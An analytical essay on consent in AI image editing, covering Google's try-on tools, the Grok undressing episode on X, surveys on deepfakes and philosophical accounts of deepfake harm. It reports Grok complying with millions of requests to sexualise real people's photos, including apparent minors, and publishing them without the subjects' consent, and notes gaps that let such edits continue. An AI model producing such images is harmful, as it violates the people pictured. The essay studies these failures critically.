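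Google could instead refuse to show women's clothes on anyone its software classifies as male. This would avoid altering the man's chest, but it would also stop him from trying on the top he had chosen. The trans woman would also be refused if the software misclassified her, and the rule would not help the absent woman. Werth rejected this approach on the grounds that men have every right to wear pink dresses.

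A better remedy for the man is a setting that keeps his body as photographed. Werth's dress picture suggests the model could already do this some of the time. The trans woman could choose a different setting. Both are using photos of themselves, so they are the best judges of how the picture should show them. But the person who uploaded the absent woman's photo could use the same settings, and an explicit option to enlarge the chest would make that misuse easier. Body settings would therefore need a separate check on who is in the photo.

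### The current rules

According to the tool's help page as of August 2026, Google still excludes lingerie and bathing suits and tells users not to upload photos of children. Users may upload their own photo or one they have permission to use, and they are "solely responsible" for having the full consent of anyone else in it. Google forbids images of other people made without their explicit consent, but the page does not describe any step where Google asks those people for consent.

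The same page says that Google does not collect or store any biometric data while someone uses the tool. Comparing an uploaded face with the account holder's would normally involve such data, so Google probably doesn't make that comparison. Shoppers therefore don't have to provide a face scan to try on clothes, but Google describes no other way to check that the photo shows the person using the tool.

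Retailers have more control over how the tool uses their pictures than people have over how it uses photos of them. The tool uses clothing pictures found through Google Image Search, and the owner of any website can fill in a form to have its pictures removed. The help page lists no similar form for someone who doesn't want other people to try clothes on a photo of her.

In December 2025 Google also began letting people use the tool without a full-length photo. Shah (2025), in *Google update lets you try on clothes with just a selfie*, describes how a user can supply a selfie and a usual clothing size, and an image model called Nano Banana generates a full-length figure. This helps shoppers who don't have a suitable photo. But asking for a selfie doesn't confirm that the person pictured is present, and Google's instructions don't mention a liveness check. If the tool accepts a saved headshot,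 someone no longer needs a full-length picture of the person they want to dress.

### Google's other try-on products

Google has since offered similar features in other products. None appears to verify that the person in the photo is the user, although one prompts users for more evidence than the others do.

Doppl, an experimental app released in June 2025, can turn the finished picture into a short video. Google's *Try on looks and discover your style with Doppl* explains that users can take outfits from their own photos or screenshots. When an image has no label saying what the garment is, the software has to recognise an unsuitable outfit from the image alone. In January 2026, Google Labs' *Doppl*, the app's help page, ruled out sheer clothing, lingerie and bathing suits. A rule against sheer clothing, if it worked, would have stopped Merkel's mesh top but not the T-shirt.

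Doppl's users had to be over 18 and signed in to a Google account. They could dress a ready-made AI model or upload a photo "of just you". That phrase is partly about composition, because the page warns that pictures with several people or pets don't work well. A photo of a former partner standing alone would meet the technical requirement. In *Google's Doppl app took off my socks*, a reviewer reported that the app refused a picture of Trump, as Try It On had done. Doppl also put an invisible watermark in its pictures and videos, which can help show that a picture came from a Google tool but not whether its subject agreed to it.

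The wardrobe in Google Photos, which began reaching users in 2026, requires the most evidence that the user is the person pictured. It catalogues the clothes in a user's photo library and shows the user wearing them in new combinations. Users must turn on Face Groups, which sorts photos by face, and select their own face. Those without one of Google's more expensive AI subscriptions also need more than 1,000 photos of themselves, so a stranger with one copied picture and no such subscription would not qualify. But the requirements don't include comparing the selected face with a live image of the user, so someone with that many photos of a partner might be able to select the partner's face.

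A large photo library also doesn't reveal who is using the phone. In *I wanted to love Google Photos' AI wardrobe feature*, Bhutani (2026) could not use try-on with his work account, so he tested it on his partner's personal one. He presumably had permission, and the feature often failed to produce a picture anyway.

Limiting the clothes to those in the library's photos of the selected person offers some protection, because the feature is less likely to put someone in an outfit they would never wear. The limit also makes the feature less useful to a trans woman who has not yet worn the clothes she wants to see on herself.

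In October 2026 Google promoted a much looser method in Gemini, its general AI app. *Google shows Gemini fitting shoppers into outfits built from screenshots* (Rijo, 2026) describes a stylist, Sydney Bordonaro, whose clients are professional athletes living across the United States. She uploads a client's photo with pictures of clothes, asks Gemini to swap boots for loafers or crop a jacket, and sends the client the result for approval. A rule that users may upload only their own photo would end this work, just as it would end the surgeon's previews. Bordonaro's clients have hired her, so they have probably agreed to such pictures in advance. But the approval they give afterwards is for the outfit, and they give it once the image already exists. Nothing in the method Rijo describes would stop someone with no such agreement from following the same steps.

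Google's requirements for other companies' apps concentrate on explicit content. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026) sets out what Google's app store, Google Play, expects of developers who offer AI image features. The store prohibits sexual content made without consent. To enforce this, Google asks developers to show that their models reject "nudify" prompts and explicit edits, and recommends filtering both prompts and outputs. One suggested test uses a prompt for a beach scene "where clothes have vanished". These measures could stop many of the worst pictures, including some like those that X users have requested from Grok. But they don't include asking the person pictured for consent, so an app could pass the tests and still put a woman in a low-cut top against her wishes.

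## Grok's image edits on X

Google's try-on tools show a picture to the person who asked for it. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can also post its pictures publicly. xAI integrated Grok into the social network X in December 2024, and users can mention its account in a thread to get a public reply. In late December 2025, users began asking it to alter real photos, and many asked it to undress women. Within weeks, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations.

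*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, by Nicolò Fontana, Vahid Rahimzadeh and Savvas Zannettou of Delft University of Technology, explains why this arrangement made abuse easier. To make and spread a sexualised picture of someone, a user previously had to find a capable tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, the photo was often already in the thread, and Grok posted the edited picture publicly in its reply. Philosophers disagree about whether an unshared deepfake wrongs its subject, but that question hardly arises when the picture is published as soon as it is made.

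### From self-promotion to other people's photos

The trend may have begun with people who consented. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated images, looked through Grok's public image feed and concluded that adult-content creators had started it by asking Grok for sexualised versions of their own photos to market themselves. Other users then made similar requests about women who had not consented. Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X* that many of these women had never posted the original photos themselves.

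Copyleaks had a commercial reason to publicise the story. In *Positioning Copyleaks as a Leader in AI Image Detection*, the marketing agency Mod Op describes looking for a news event to accompany the launch of Copyleaks's detection software, and calls the research an "observational review". But the news site Indicator also noticed that adult creators accounted for a sizable part of the visible feed. Some of those creators were AI-generated, so their pictures had no real subject who could consent.

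Fortune (2026) reported that in late December Grok apparently began granting many requests to edit photos other people had posted. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

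The non-profit AI Forensics found threads in which people posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as depicting them as a ballerina, and other users then asked it to sexualise the same picture. Most of these examples involved teenagers, and a sexual image of a child is unacceptable whoever asks for it, but the same thing could easily have happened to an adult. X had some useful evidence about consent in these threads, because it knew which account had posted the photo and which was asking for the new edit.

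### Two restrictions in January

X first restricted who could make requests, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026 (8 January according to Conger and colleagues). A subscription may help a platform trace a user who breaks the rules, but it doesn't show whether the subject consented. In a comment published by the University of Oxford (2026), an expert objected that X appeared to be treating creating non-consensual sexual images as a premium service.

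On 14 January X restricted what all users, including subscribers, could request from Grok. Euronews' *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's promise of "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

Sexualised output on X fell. In AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), about half of the images sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire, compared with under 10% on 13 and 14 January. The second restriction had barely begun by then, so it can't explain most of the drop. The subscription requirement may have helped, and X may have added safeguards without announcing them. Some users may also have lost interest, as Indicator had expected.

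Journalists soon found gaps in the restriction. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok now ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people. Kirkpatrick's objection to deepfakes that nobody shares would apply to pictures made on the app or website too.

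In April, X's safety team said it prohibited users from "using our tools to undress real people". International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* later reported that such material was still on Grok's website. xAI and X did not answer questions about the material, but it disappeared shortly afterwards.

### Estimating the size of the surge

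The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the images Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 images, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to about 4.6 million images gives 3,002,712.

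The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error makes little difference to the larger estimate, but with only 101 images, it could put the figure for children between about 19,000 and 28,000. Classification errors could move that figure further.

For a narrower estimate, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. The journalists also checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, most likely showed women in a sexualised way.

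Neither figure counts only non-consensual images. Newswav reported that the CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the people shown had agreed. Its three million therefore includes pictures of unwilling women, creators' pictures of themselves and pictures of people who do not exist. Copyleaks did try to count non-consensual images, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* quotes its estimate of about one per minute at one point around the New Year. The CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images per minute around that time. The gap does not show that most of the subjects consented, because Copyleaks looked at a different set of images over a shorter time.

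Even so, the CCDH's estimate is strong evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. A system that produces so many sexualised pictures of real people without checking for consent will violate many of those people, even if a substantial minority consented.

### What Grok produced after the restrictions

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou studied a later period, when both restrictions were in force. They asked X for data under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that lets researchers request public information from large platforms, but X declined. So they used ten of their own accounts to visit Grok's public replies page at random times from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Each visit returned about 20 recent conversations.

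The researchers collected 2,039,067 conversations in this way, and Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them. They could analyse only 50,041 of these, because the pictures in the other 1,436 were no longer available. Users or moderators had probably deleted some of the missing pictures. If people delete abusive pictures more often than harmless ones, the study undercounts abuse.

Qwen3.5, an open AI model, checked whether the user in each conversation had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations on both counts. A human annotator reviewed them all and confirmed 1,526, rejecting 42% of the flags. A platform relying on a similar model alone would therefore block many harmless pictures before it even considered consent.

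The team used a language model to help sort the confirmed conversations into 11 types of edit. The shares total more than 100% because one conversation could include several types.

| Type of edit | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Clothing removed or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A specific costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
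| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
| A different or more transparent material | 14.7% |
| Enlarged body parts | 10.3% |
| Changes to the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
| Swimwear | 5.2% |
| Changes to the face or expression | 5.1% |

*Nudification*, using AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear undressed, was therefore only part of the problem. Three-quarters of the conversations combined at least two types of edit. Fontana and colleagues warn that a filter for nudity or explicit words would miss much of this, because a change of pose or costume can look innocent on its own. They recommend that platforms check the whole conversation, including the original photo and any second image showing the outfit, before publishing a picture. That would help a system recognise a sexualised result, but it would not show whether the subject wanted it.

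Swimwear edits were rare, but the study has no data from before January, so it cannot show whether X's restriction on bikinis was the reason. Comparing the study's results with the CCDH's 65% does not show how much the restrictions achieved either. The CCDH counted any picture that met its definition, whereas the Delft team counted only pictures of real people that a user had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise.

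### The people in the pictures and the people who asked

In 85.9% of the conversations, the user targeted one person. The model classified 80.9% of all the people targeted as feminine-looking and 19.1% as masculine-looking. Content creators made up 25.1%, celebrities 23.9%, private individuals 22.7%, adult-content creators 6.2% and politicians 5.3%. The rest were in other categories.

Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often. He had published a picture of himself in a bikini, but consenting to one picture does not mean consenting to others that strangers make later.

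The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for any image. The 170 users who appeared more than once, a fifth of the group, accounted for 56.2% of the conversations, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%.

Suspending repeat requesters would therefore help, but only partly. If X had suspended each of the 170 straight after their first confirmed request, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 pictures (45%), assuming that it detected every first request at once and that nobody returned with another account. The rule would also be unfair to a creator who often edited her own photos, unless X could tell her apart from someone who kept targeting others.

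### What "me" and "her" can show

The researchers could not tell from X's public data whether the person in a picture had consented. They also could not verify who was making a request or whether that user was the person in the photo, so they relied on how the request was worded. An annotator read all 1,526 conversations and classified 57 requests as first-person, meaning that users presented themselves as the subject, and 1,469 as third-person, meaning that they referred to someone else.

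This is a simple form of context inference, and the study used it to make two estimates of prevalence. Non-consensual requests appear in 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations analysed if all 1,526 are counted as non-consensual, and in 2.94% if the 57 first-person requests are left out.

Neither wording proves whether the subject consented. A user who writes "me" is only claiming to be the person in the photo. A former partner could post a woman's photo from an account in her name and write as if he were her. If X announced that it would accept first-person requests, people who wanted to misuse the feature would also have a reason to write that way, and the wording would become less reliable.

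"Her" is also ambiguous. A creator's manager might make the request with her permission, or a couple might edit a photo together from one partner's account. A creator might also refer to herself in the third person as part of her act. These cases are probably a small minority on a public platform where strangers can edit each other's photos. Fontana and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of the third-person requests were non-consensual, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether any individual request was.

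The range from 2.94% to 3.05% therefore understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only different ways of treating the 57 first-person requests. If one in ten of the third-person requests had the subject's permission, the prevalence would fall to about 2.6%. Missed or wrongly confirmed conversations could also move it in either direction.

A face match with a liveness check could have shown which of the 57 users were in their own pictures, but not whether the subjects of the third-person requests had agreed. X also had evidence that the researchers did not use, such as whether the same account had posted the original photo or whether its owner had complained about earlier edits.

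### Where the annotators disagreed

Before the full review, three of the researchers independently labelled the same 200 conversations. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators agree completely and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.725 for whether the user had requested intimate imagery and 0.736 for whether Grok had complied. Agreement was substantial, but one annotator could still confirm a conversation that another would reject. Only one person reviewed the 2,643 flagged conversations, because the team wanted to limit how many people saw disturbing material.

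The annotators sometimes disagreed because a picture or an earlier post was missing. In other cases they disagreed about whether a photo showed a real person, whether the original and edited pictures showed the same people, what counted as intimate, or whether an edit had made an image more explicit. To apply a rule about "real people" in "revealing clothing", a platform has to answer the same questions before it posts the picture.

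Two annotators agreed much less about the subject's public role, with a kappa of 0.441. They most often disagreed about whether someone was a private individual, a content creator or an adult-content creator. The model matched the agreed role only 52% of the time. This is a serious problem for any system that uses a subject's profession as a clue to consent. Such a system might rate an adult-content creator as more likely to have agreed to a sexualised picture, but it would sometimes misclassify a private woman as one. Even a correct classification would not show that the creator had agreed to a stranger's request.

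What counts as intimate also depends on the subject. Suppose someone asks Grok to remove a Muslim woman's headscarf and leave the rest of her clothes unchanged. She may feel that strangers are seeing her undressed, while another woman might freely post a similar picture of herself. The edited picture would not meet the CCDH's definition of sexualised, since it shows no revealing clothing or sexual pose. The Delft team let its annotators decide what "intimate" meant, and says this may have limited its coverage of culture-specific forms of intimacy.

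Adding clothes can also violate someone. Futurism describes a trend in early January for pictures of women in bikinis with swastikas on them, and one of the women was a Jewish Holocaust survivor. A classifier that measured exposed skin would score her picture the same as one of any other woman in a bikini. A system would need to know something about her life to recognise the particular cruelty of the edit. Asking the subject first would avoid the need to define intimacy for everyone, because she could refuse for her own reasons.

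### What a blanket restriction costs

X's rule of 14 January depends on what the picture shows, with no exception for people who edit photos of themselves. The adult creators who reportedly began the trend lost a way to promote their work. Where X enforces it, the rule also stops people from previewing a bikini on themselves, as Google's ban on swimwear does. X accepts these false refusals because it has no step for finding out who is in the photo.

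Going by the Delft figures, refusing every request may still be the better choice if X must apply one rule to everyone. If all 57 first-person users were telling the truth and nobody in the third-person requests had consented, refusing every request would have prevented about 26 harmful completions for each false refusal. But this ratio covers only sexualised edits that Grok completed after X announced its restriction. It leaves out creators who had already given up and people who asked for non-sexual edits, such as a softer jaw.

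Blocking specific phrases might preserve more harmless uses. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated phrases whose only purpose was nudification and degradation. It argues that X could block these phrases without unduly affecting people who want other kinds of image. Someone could still ask Grok to soften her jaw, for example. But the filter would also block a creator who used one of the phrases about her own photo, and it would miss requests whose sexual meaning comes from an attached picture.

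Alternatively, X could let only the account that posted a photo request a revealing edit of it. This would have stopped the strangers replying in the threads that AI Forensics described, and it would still let adult creators edit pictures they had posted of themselves. But posting a photo does not prove that the user is the person in it, and many of Grok's targets had never posted the originals. To protect them, X would need an identity check, at least for requests to make an image more revealing.

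Without a check beforehand, the subject has to find the picture and ask for its removal. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote to Grok on 5 January, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported sexualised pictures of herself to X. According to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the platform removed some but replied that others broke no rules. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* mentions another woman who deleted her account after users targeted her.

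An audit from before the Grok episode suggests that X wrongly put copyright claims ahead of complaints about consent. Fontana and colleagues recount that Qiwei and colleagues reported intimate images to X in 2024. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for breach of copyright. A woman whose former partner took the photo may not own the copyright, so she might not be able to use the faster procedure.

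### The investigations in Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering it and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Its strictest duties apply to content such as intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

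Ofcom also planned its own tests. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records that Ofcom's researchers were, in February and March 2026, to use accounts and devices that the regulator controlled. That period overlaps with the Delft study. Such tests could show how Grok responds to the same request from the subject and from someone else, because the testers, unlike the CCDH and the Delft team, would know who had consented.

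Ofcom's investigation was still open when it updated its page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October. The regulator had found that some users could see pornography without proving they were adults, and X had corrected this. Ofcom therefore set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful content, though it may return to it, and narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had made no findings on those duties and promised another update later in the year. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond.

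*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced the Commission's own case on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal content and harm related to gender-based violence. It is also examining whether X should have sent it a special risk report before introducing Grok's functions. These questions concern the company's preparations, so the Commission should not have to establish whether each person in millions of pictures had consented.

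The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December 2026, when the law scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In her view, X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle says that Grok later generated at least 23,000 such images, but that figure is the CCDH's estimate of *sexualised* images of children, which includes images in swimwear and may be broader than the legal category of abuse material.

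Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions, such as the EU ban on nudification tools that took effect that week, will achieve much if regulators do not enforce the duties X already had. Those duties applied before the first creator asked Grok to edit her own photo. At that stage, X could have assessed the risk of someone else making the same request, and could have required evidence of the subject's consent before Grok posted a picture.

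## When people object to synthetic images, and why

The researchers who studied Grok could count requests but could not ask the people in the pictures what they objected to. Researchers can at least survey the public, and two surveys from 2024 found strong opposition to sexual deepfakes (realistic synthetic sexual images or recordings of real people). In both, the premise was that the person shown had not consented, so the results show what makes a non-consensual image worse but not how much difference consent would make.

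### Imagining a deepfake of yourself

*Violation of my body* (2024) surveyed 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. The 18 scenarios varied who had made the deepfake, why, and what it showed. Respondents judged how acceptable it was to make the deepfake, to share it in three ways and to seek it out.

Survey respondents strongly opposed making the deepfakes described to them and opposed sharing them even more, especially when the content showed a sexual act. Some found seeking out such content more acceptable. Respondents were more lenient when the maker was an intimate partner, and their answers also varied with their gender and their attitudes to sexual consent. With 315 people and 18 scenarios, the study is better at showing this broad pattern than at measuring small differences between scenarios.

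In every scenario, someone had made the deepfake without the respondent's knowledge. The only consensual images the researchers asked about for comparison were genuine intimate ones. The survey therefore can't show whether someone who rejected a sexual deepfake would have accepted the same one if they had agreed to it. Adding a consensual version of each scenario would have doubled the number to 36 and let the researchers test whether people objected only to the content, in which case consent would barely change their ratings, or only to the lack of consent, in which case their objection would disappear.

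"Without their knowledge" also combines whether a person knew about a picture with whether they refused it. They may have known and refused, or may never have had the chance to refuse. A partner who makes a feminised portrait of a trans woman as a surprise present has acted without her knowledge, but she may be delighted. The researchers did not ask whether respondents were trans, so we can't tell from their results how trans people would judge such a case.

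### Attitudes in ten countries

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey. In May and June 2023, the polling company YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Only 28.1% knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so respondents received an explanation before rating a list of acts from −2 (definitely should not be a crime) to 2 (definitely should be).

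The table compares average ratings for acts involving ordinary people. Cohen's *d* expresses each difference relative to how widely the answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Act rated more deserving of criminalisation | Compared with | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing deepfake pornography | Viewing it | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Filming or photographing someone without consent | Making deepfake pornography | 0.56 | 0.50 |
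| Paying someone to make deepfake pornography | Making it oneself | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Posting or sending real images without consent | Sharing deepfake pornography | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Respondents judged a genuine intimate photo more severely than a deepfake, even though a good deepfake can look the same. Their judgement depended on how the image was made, which a viewer may be unable to tell from the picture.

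Respondents also rated how strongly they agreed that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a digitally altered video of them without permission. The median answer in every country was 1, the strongest disagreement on a seven-point scale. Averages ranged from 1.4 in Denmark and Spain to 1.8 in Australia, South Korea and the United States.

The optional written comments seem to show larger differences between countries than the ratings do. Coders found condemnation in 60.8% of the French comments and 25.7% of the South Korean ones. But only 7.8% of respondents left a usable comment, the team relied on machine translation, and the coders' agreement was little better than chance (median kappa 0.173). The ratings are better evidence, and suggest that people in all ten countries broadly agreed.

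Women and men differed more clearly. Women rated viewing deepfake pornography of celebrities 0.58 points more deserving of criminalisation than men did, and the smallest gap, for paying someone to make it, was 0.37 points. A company that asked a mostly male panel to label harmful images might get more lenient labels. The researchers left non-binary people out of the gender comparisons because only 93 took part, and they did not report results for trans women and men separately.

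Umbach and colleagues regard deepfake pornography as non-consensual by nature. But the explanation they showed respondents described only AI that swaps other people's faces onto pornographic actors. It did not mention consent, so some respondents may have been objecting to pornography or to fakery.

### What other studies add

Two later experiments varied more of the circumstances. In *It's still abuse*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave short scenarios to 7,231 people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents considered it less acceptable to target an intimate partner than a celebrity, and less acceptable to distribute an image than to make one for personal use. Umbach and colleagues had found almost no difference between celebrities and ordinary people (0.03 points), but they asked about criminal law. People may think two acts equally deserve to be crimes and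 still consider one a worse betrayal.

Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,925 adults in the same three countries to test whether a victim's gender and race affect attitudes (*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*). Both experiments were about abuse, so neither compared a consensual image with a non-consensual one.

The closest evidence on consent comes from an earlier Chinese study of people familiar with deepfakes. According to Umbach and colleagues' summary, these users considered informed consent, privacy protection and the absence of deception relevant to whether a deepfake was acceptable. This suggests that consent matters to people, but it doesn't show how much consent would change their view of a particular image.

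Entertainment value also softened judgements in the Chinese study and in another that Umbach and colleagues review. The women in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) rarely saw deepfakes as entertainment and described them as inherently dangerous and easy to use as weapons. The researchers link the harm to gender norms, family dynamics and cultural taboos, so it may matter a great deal whether a woman's relatives see the picture.

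### Is a private image worse than a fantasy?

Respondents objected less to images that stay private. In an interview with Malbas (2019), in *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma*, Carl Öhman, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, discussed his argument that it is hard to say what is wrong with making one. Suppose someone makes a pornographic deepfake from a woman's public videos, knowing that she would disapprove. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody can distribute the result. Öhman describes three claims that all seem plausible:

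1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally permissible.
3. Given those guarantees, there is no morally relevant difference between the deepfake and the fantasy.

These claims can't all be true. Öhman considers the reply that a deepfake takes more effort than a fantasy, but effort doesn't make an elaborate fantasy wrong, and people would still object to a deepfake made with one click. A deepfake is also a physical file, but that matters mainly because files can be shared, and in this example the deepfake never is.

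His own solution is to look beyond the individual picture. He argues that the secret deepfake, considered alone, is no worse than the fantasy, but that deepfake pornography as a practice helps reduce women to sexual objects, whereas fantasising in general does not depend on such a practice. He thinks this explains why a pornographic deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush.

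This solution gives the woman in the picture no complaint of her own, because it treats the wrong as done to women as a group. It also makes a man's complaint depend on how often such things happen to men, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said that someone had made deepfake pornography of them, but women were 85.8% of the victims in Reddit discussions that Le and Döring analysed, according to TU Ilmenau's *Non-consensual deepfake pornography*. A man who finds a sexual deepfake of himself shouldn't need to settle this disagreement before he can say that someone wronged him.

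A better response is to reject the third claim. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020), questions whether turning a fantasy into an image makes no moral difference. A fantasy stays in one person's head, while a deepfake uses recordings of the woman's face to make something new that she would not have allowed. Kirkpatrick's argument about authority over one's image explains why that could wrong her even if she never learned of it. Anyone who thinks only experienced or social harm matters will still agree with Öhman about the isolated case. But in practice a developer can't offer the guarantees that Öhman's case assumes, because users can copy files and companies can leak them.

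Öhman's approach also implies that consent may not be enough. He discusses a fraternity that paid Black students to pose as slaves at an annual ball. The students had agreed, but many people on campus still thought the event was wrong because of what it meant for Black people generally. The same applies to the transphobic jokes people made by using Snapchat's filter on their own faces.

### Using a likeness against someone's will

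De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is using data about a person's face or voice to portray them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. People recognise each other by face and voice, so a realistic fake interferes with how someone's social identity forms. De Ruiter also draws on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means to our own ends.

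This account allows for good deepfakes. De Ruiter mentions software that restores a voice to people who have lost theirs to illness. She also notes that the technology lets people see themselves in situations they could not reach in real life. A trans woman who feminises her own selfie before she can have surgery does much the same.

De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person shown would object, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. In her view, a deepfake may be acceptable without explicit consent if the person's disapproval is not known, foreseeable or probable, which leaves room for inferring their wishes from context. But a system that did this would have to predict the wishes of a particular person, and general public attitudes would be poor evidence of them.

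She also thinks a deepfake can be wrong even when its subject consents. In one of her examples, an extremist politician agrees to let his campaign secretly commission a fake recording of him making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The recording is clearly recognisable as fake so that he can disown it. His consent doesn't make it acceptable, because its purpose is to stir up ethnic tension.

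The main difficulty for de Ruiter's account is that people in power often dislike how others portray them. She describes a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele makes Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump, then reveals the trick to warn viewers about deepfakes. If Obama's objection were enough to make the video wrong, politicians could veto much satire. De Ruiter could reply that Peele revealed the fake and had a good purpose, but she also calls the subject's unwillingness the key factor. Kirkpatrick tries to separate permissible uses of someone's image from wrongful simulations of them. Some such distinction is necessary, because otherwise people could use a right against abuse to block criticism.

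De Ruiter says that a non-consensual pornographic deepfake wrongs its subject even if nobody else sees it. In Öhman's case the image is secret, so the subject doesn't see it either, and a picture that only its maker sees can't easily disrupt her identity among other people. To condemn it, de Ruiter has to rely on the Kantian part of her argument, that the maker has used the woman for his own ends against her will.

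### DignifAI: adding clothes without consent

In late January 2024, users of 4chan's far-right "politically incorrect" message board began a campaign they called DignifAI, which used edited photos to add clothing to real women. Kaplan (2024), in *4chan users launched a misogynistic AI-based campaign*, counted more than 1,200 posts about it on 4chan within days. On 2 February the conservative influencer Jack Posobiec promoted it on X. PetaPixel's *An AI Image App That Puts Clothes on Nude Women* (2024) reported that the tool was an offline version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but 404 Media's *DignifAI* reported that some of the pictures seemed to have been made with ordinary editing software such as Photoshop.

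The edits went beyond clothes. Dazed's *4chan users are using AI to dignify your thirst traps* described men removing women's tattoos to make them look more traditional. A Yahoo News report carried by WFTV quoted an anonymous 4chan user who recommended loose sweaters and dresses that covered the shoulders and knees, and suggested showing the women gardening, cleaning or caring for others.

A rule against nudity or sexual content would allow these pictures. A classifier that compared exposed skin before and after the edit would score the new version as safer. X's restriction on revealing clothing would not apply, and Google's list of excluded garments would allow the sweater. Yet UltraViolet, a women's advocacy group, petitioned Meta, TikTok and X to ban the material because it shamed and harassed women by manipulating their images without consent.

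Someone who saw only a woman in a sweater, and knew nothing of the campaign around the picture, would have no reason to find it sexual. This weakens one defence of content-based rules, which is that the campaign was sexual. Nic Coppage, a social worker quoted in the Yahoo report, said that adding or removing clothes "reduces women to sexual objects" either way. The editors did treat the original photos as too sexual, which partly supports this view.

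Deception doesn't explain much of the harm either, because viewers who knew what the hashtag meant knew that someone had altered the photo. The harm comes mostly from strangers overruling a woman's choice about how to appear and publishing their correction as a judgement on her. De Ruiter's account explains the harm of overruling her choice well, since a woman who shows her tattoos has good reason to resent a version of herself without them. Öhman's attention to wider practices helps explain the harm of publishing the judgement, because more than a thousand posts about how women should dress can put pressure on women who are in none of the pictures.

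The same edit could be harmless if the woman consents to it. She might want to hide her tattoos in a photo for a job application, or see herself in the more modest clothes she plans to wear after a religious conversion. A feature that refuses these edits to everyone would falsely refuse her.

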